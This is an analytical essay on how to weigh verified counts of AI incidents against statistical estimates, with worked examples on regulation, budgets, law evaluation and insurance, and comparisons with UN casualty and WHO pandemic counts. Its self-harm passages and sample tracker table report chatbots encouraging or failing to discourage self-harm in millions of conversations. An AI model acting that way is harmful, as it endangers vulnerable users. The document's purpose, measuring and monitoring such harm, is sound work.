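With 40 verified injuries, the regulator doesn't need to know the reporting rate precisely. The total exceeds 100 if the rate is below 40%, and the rates researchers have measured for hospital injuries and for fraud complaints to agencies were all lower. With ten verified injuries, the total exceeds 100 only if the rate is below 10%, which is much harder to establish.

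In the last row, the decision depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a needless inquiry costs $2 million and overlooking a dangerous product costs $18 million. An inquiry is then worthwhile if the chance that the total exceeds 100 is greater than 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%. If every reporting rate from 3% to 15% is equally likely, that chance is about 58%, so the regulator should open an inquiry. This rough estimate would not justify a ban that would cost $162 million if needless, because that would require a chance of 90%.

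Some thresholds apply to harm per use, such as injuries per million miles. Determining whether one has been crossed requires a measure of exposure, such as total miles driven, even if the incident count is perfect.

### Dividing money among risks

Verified counts are least suitable for ranking different harms, because each harm has its own reporting rate. In this invented example, a government divides $10 million between two risks:

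| | Robotaxi injuries | Wrongful loan refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Verified incidents | 300 | 60 |
| Reporting rate | 30% | 1% |
| True total | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Budget in proportion to verified incidents | $8.3 million | $1.7 million |
| Budget in proportion to true totals | $1.4 million | $8.6 million |

The robotaxi count is five times the loan refusal count, so the ranking reverses if the reporting rate for robotaxi injuries is more than five times the rate for loan refusals. In this example the reporting rate is 30 times as high, so the government would need only a rough estimate of the two rates to see that the counts give the wrong order.

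*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* doesn't record where the incidents happened, and it advises against reading its figures as global. A ministry that divided a child-safety budget by the study's categories would probably spend too little on slow harms, because they rarely become reportable events.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes triage based on its six phases. Harms with few or no recorded incidents might need only passive monitoring, while rapidly growing or persistently uncontrolled ones would get investigators at once. This would save money if the phases were reliable, but for driverless cars, the phases inferred from news reports matched official records barely better than chance. A harm that nobody reports would also fall in the first phase, get the least attention and so remain unreported. Reserving part of the budget for surveys and audits would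 reduce that risk. The study itself recommends regional centres that train local investigators and offer whistleblowers anonymous channels.

Even with accurate totals, a budget should also reflect how severe each harm is and how much of it a given sum can prevent. In *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, an early version of their monitoring study, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) advise particular care when comparing different harms. Misallocation can also last for years, because a neglected harm generates few reports that would reveal the neglect.

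### Judging whether a law worked

A law that requires AI incidents to be reported changes the verified count even if the number of incidents stays the same. The verified count is therefore enough to judge the law only for events whose reporting the law doesn't affect, such as deaths that the authorities already investigate. For other events, judging the law requires an estimate that includes separate evidence of how often they were reported before and after it took effect.

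A random sample avoids much of the problem. Suppose reviewers examine a random 2,000 automated loan refusals before a law takes effect and find that 60 (3%) were wrongful, then examine another 2,000 a year later and find 40 (2%). The 95% confidence interval for the decrease runs from almost zero to about two percentage points. This is modest evidence of improvement. A comparison with lenders the law doesn't cover could show whether refusals were becoming fairer anyway.

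The first sample has to be collected before the law takes effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so in early December 2026 less than a month remained to collect a baseline. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027, which leaves a year to collect one properly.

Legislators who misread the result might repeal a useful law because it revealed more incidents, or keep a useless one because companies had learned to report less.

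### Pricing insurance

An insurer pays only for claims, so the true total of incidents can be the wrong number for setting a premium. Suppose 1,000 companies buy cover and ten of them claim $200,000 each for incidents in one year. The expected cost is $2,000 per policy. If another ten claims from that year are still to come, the cost is $4,000, and an insurer who charges $2,000 will lose money. But if the insurer also prices in 80 incidents for which nobody will ever claim, the premium rises to $20,000 and customers leave. The unclaimed incidents still matter because a court ruling or a new reporting law could turn some of them into claims.

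Insurers normally refine their prices as claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for AI agents, because the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace it grows 64-fold in two years, so old claims involve products very different from current ones. They recommend using performance test scores as an additional pricing input, along with a shared database that combines public incidents with policyholders' private records. However, a test may not resemble how customers use the agent.

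Records of past incidents can't show what a large failure would cost if none has happened yet. According to the same report, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If their shares are equal, a defect in one company's model could affect about 270 of the 1,000 policyholders at once. The claims would come to $54 million, 27 times the $2 million the insurer expected for the year. Insurers have to model such scenarios separately. They may be unable to pay claims if they set premiums too low, but companies will use AI agents without cover if premiums are too high.

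### How the UN counts civilian deaths

The United Nations human rights office, OHCHR, has used both verified counts and estimates. Its Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine publishes counts of casualties it has verified. The mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October 2026.

Verification takes time. Two weeks after bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha on 2 November, the Ukrainian authorities put the number of dead at 72. By then, the monitoring mission had confirmed that dozens of them were civilians and was still checking the rest, according to its publication *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026).

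The counts therefore grow after they are first published. The mission first reported at least 148 people killed and 929 injured in October 2025 (Global Issues, *Ukrainian civilian casualties rise 27 per cent compared to last year*, 2025). A year later, its figures for that same month were 183 and 1,021. The mission's statement that casualties rose by 95% compares a new count for October 2026 with a count for October 2025 that had been updated for a year. The rise is 118% if both months are compared as first published.

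Verified counts also depend on access. The October 2026 total includes 12 civilians killed in Russian-occupied territory, but Russian authorities said at least 90 people had died there. Verified civilian deaths were 30 times as high in the rest of Ukraine as in occupied territory. If the Russian figure were right and all 90 were civilians, the ratio would be four to one. The mission couldn't verify most of the Russian claims, so neither ratio is a sound basis for comparing the two areas.

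For Syria, OHCHR added an estimate to its count of recorded deaths. It had no access to the country, and the UN Human Rights Council had asked it to assess how many people ten years of war had killed. OHCHR's *Civilian deaths in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2023) merged records from eight sources and identified 350,209 people killed, including fighters, by full name, date and province of death. Analysts then estimated missing details, such as whether a victim was a civilian, and used overlaps between the lists to estimate the number of unrecorded deaths.

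OHCHR published its documented and estimated counts separately. UN News (2022) gives 143,350 documented civilian deaths and a further 163,537 estimated statistically, or 306,887 in all. Anyone who rejects the estimate can still use the documented count.

In August 2014, OHCHR reported 191,369 deaths in Syria. It then suspended the count because it could no longer maintain its standards of verification, according to its later statement to the Council, and resumed in 2019. The suspension was defensible, but a reader in 2018 who took the 2014 figure for the current toll would have missed four years of deaths.

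### WHO's pandemic estimate

The World Health Organization (WHO) had to combine data from countries with very different death records. Its *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) gives a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million for 2020 and 2021. Excess deaths are total deaths minus the number expected without a pandemic, so the figure includes people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed and is reduced by deaths that restrictions prevented, such as those on the roads. On the day WHO published the estimate, its dashboard showed 6.24 million reported COVID-19 deaths, according to CIDRAP's *WHO notes 15 million excess deaths over 2 COVID years*, even though the dashboard covered four more months.

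India objected most strongly. According to the news site Devex, it had reported 481,000 COVID-19 deaths, while WHO estimated 4.74 million excess deaths there, and the government had asked WHO to wait a decade before publishing. India called WHO's data collection system "statistically unsound and scientifically questionable", The National (2022) reported. It also argued that a model suited to small countries such as Tunisia might not suit a population of 1.3 billion.

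Jon Wakefield, who advised WHO on the estimates, replied that the figure for India used only Indian data and didn't come from the global model. Down To Earth's *Some 14.9 million people died due to COVID-19 globally* reports the exchange. His reply answers the complaint about Tunisia, but not every possible doubt about the Indian data.

The dispute looks much smaller for 2020 alone. Registered deaths in India rose by about 470,000 that year, or 6.2%, from 7.6 million to 8.1 million. WHO's estimate for 2020 was 830,000, less than twice as high. The other 3.9 million or so estimated deaths were in 2021, so a table by year would have shown readers much more about the disagreement than the two-year total did.

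WHO later lowered its estimate of excess deaths in Germany because its projection of normal deaths had been too low. A small error in the projection can change the excess a lot. If a country records 1,000,000 deaths against a projected 950,000, the excess is 50,000. Raising the projection by 1% cuts the excess by 19%.

### Arguments for each approach

The best argument for verified counts is that other people can check them. A company that disputes an incident can look up the source and ask for a correction, and removing one bad entry doesn't affect the others. Supporters of estimates reply that such a check covers only recorded incidents. An auditor could find no mistakes in a tracker's entries without learning that it had missed 99% of incidents.

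Verified cases are also easier to defend in a dispute. A regulator can fine a company over a documented injury, but an estimated injury has no named victim, date or medical record. This is a good reason not to base penalties on estimates. It matters less for budgets and research programmes, because they don't involve accusing anyone.

Verifying and counting incidents requires few assumptions, but most uses of the count require more. Anyone who treats the count as the total assumes that every incident was reported, and anyone who uses counts to rank harms assumes that all of them are reported at the same rate. An analyst who publishes an estimate at least has to state an assumption that others can challenge.

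The usual response is to write "at least" before the number, but those words are easily lost. The Ukraine mission wrote that at least 372 civilians had died in October 2026. A day later, a UN News story republished in Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) gave "the number of civilians killed (372)".

Critics of estimates worry that readers will mistake a guess for a measurement when it is given to several digits. Publishing a range, as WHO did, helps, but the disputes over capture-recapture show that a range can leave out the uncertainty about which model to use. Reporting the results of several reasonable models is more honest, even if it makes the range much harder to use.

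A more serious objection is that analysts can choose a model because it produces the answer they want. People in advocacy organisations told Mengesha and colleagues that evidence of rising harm would make their case much more persuasive. A company selling chatbots has the opposite incentive. Neither would have to invent data, because reasonable modelling choices can change the conclusion.

The researchers' own work shows how easily this happens. In April 2026 they classified chatbots and self-harm as "escalating", because matching incidents in the OECD's monitor appeared to show a huge rise in harm while the number of people using chatbots for emotional support grew by about 40%. The later version counted conversations instead of people and used OpenAI's test results, which changed the classification to "mitigating". For driverless cars the label stayed the same, but the estimated fall in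 crashes per mile went from 7% to 42%, mainly because the researchers revised the mileage. Nothing suggests that they wanted a particular answer, and the later methods seem better. But an official who saw only the two self-harm labels might have credited some new policy with the apparent improvement.

Analysts can limit motivated choices by publishing the question and method before they look at the data. This wouldn't remove the problem, since they may already know roughly what the data contain. Counting leaves similar room for motivated choices. For self-harm in 2025, an analyst can cite the OECD monitor's 77 raw entries or the three cases left after cleaning, depending on whether they want an alarming or reassuring figure. India's request for a ten-year delay suggests that a government can also have reasons to prefer the lower official count.

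### What practitioners asked for

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, 31 by video and 11 in writing. They then surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom they had already consulted, for a total of 57 people. The 42 included ten consultants, seven people each from financial services and civil society, and five from government.

One government adviser said that even a lower bound on how common incidents are would help with risk assessments and communication between departments. Cleaned tracker data could already provide that lower bound for some harms. In financial services, compliance teams relied on news links that colleagues shared. People there thought that trends in their sector could support security reviews and insurance underwriting. Some participants had little use for incident data, because their work on future threats depends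 on what new models can do.

In the survey, 29 of the 44 respondents gave the highest score to the need for better ways to track how incidents change over time. All but two said they would use results on a dashboard if they could trust them. Trust would require a reproducible method, clear rules for what counts, openness about biases and gaps, and consistency over time.

These answers probably overstate general demand. The researchers don't explain how they recruited participants, and they described the project to them before asking how useful it would be. The survey included nobody from healthcare or the media.

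The researchers write that respondents found it especially difficult to know which risks are increasing, but on the scale as printed, 23 of the 44 placed this task towards "very easy" and only 13 towards "very hard". The printed labels may be reversed, since the interviews support the researchers' reading.

### A format for publishing both numbers

A tracker could serve most of these decisions by publishing verified cases, an estimated range and exposure as separate figures. Each entry would list what someone had checked and the assumptions behind the estimate. The tracker would also list rule changes that affect the trend and keep the first published figures beside the revised ones, so that readers can compare periods using figures from the same length of time after each period ended.

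Where the evidence is too weak to support an estimate, the entry should read "cannot be estimated" instead of zero or a blank. Mengesha and colleagues fear that people could use this label to justify doing nothing, so the entry should also name the missing data and who might hold it. For cyberattacks on large financial companies, for example, they suggest that the authorities who receive breach reports may already have enough data for an estimate.

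A sample entry for chatbots and self-harm in the United States, using their figures for 2025, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | In how many conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm did a chatbot encourage them or fail to discourage them? |
| Verified cases | Six individual cases in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD's monitor. A public source makes each allegation. The lists may overlap, so the figures cannot be added. |
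| Estimated total | About 4 million conversations (2–8 million), probably too high |
| Exposure | About 12 million relevant conversations (8–18 million) |
| Harm per use | About 33%, compared with 60% in 2024. The change could be anything from an 80% fall to a 70% rise. |
| Main assumptions | ChatGPT represents all chatbots, the share of users in distress stayed constant, and failure rates in difficult tests apply to ordinary use |
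| Rule changes | The OECD's monitor changed its classification method in November 2024 |
| Revisions | "Escalating" in April 2026, "mitigating" in the later version, after changes to the question and data |
| Cannot be estimated | Resulting injuries and deaths. Chatbot companies and hospitals each hold part of the missing data. |

The verified cases and the estimate measure different things. The experiences of the six people in the verified cases could help a lawyer or an engineer, while the estimate of 4 million conversations is more relevant to a regulator deciding whether to demand data from the companies.

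Journalists will still want a single sentence. Qualifications tend to disappear when others repeat a number, so the tracker should write that sentence itself and include both figures: "Public records describe at least six alleged cases, and researchers estimate that chatbots mishandled between 2 and 8 million conversations."

Participants heard that answering one such question takes an hour or two, and 35 of the 44 survey respondents said they would have the time. An hour or two may be enough to search a tracker and find a published measure of use, but it seems short for an estimate as elaborate as the one for self-harm. A tracker with few staff would do better to maintain a handful of entries carefully than to publish hundreds that nobody has time to revise.
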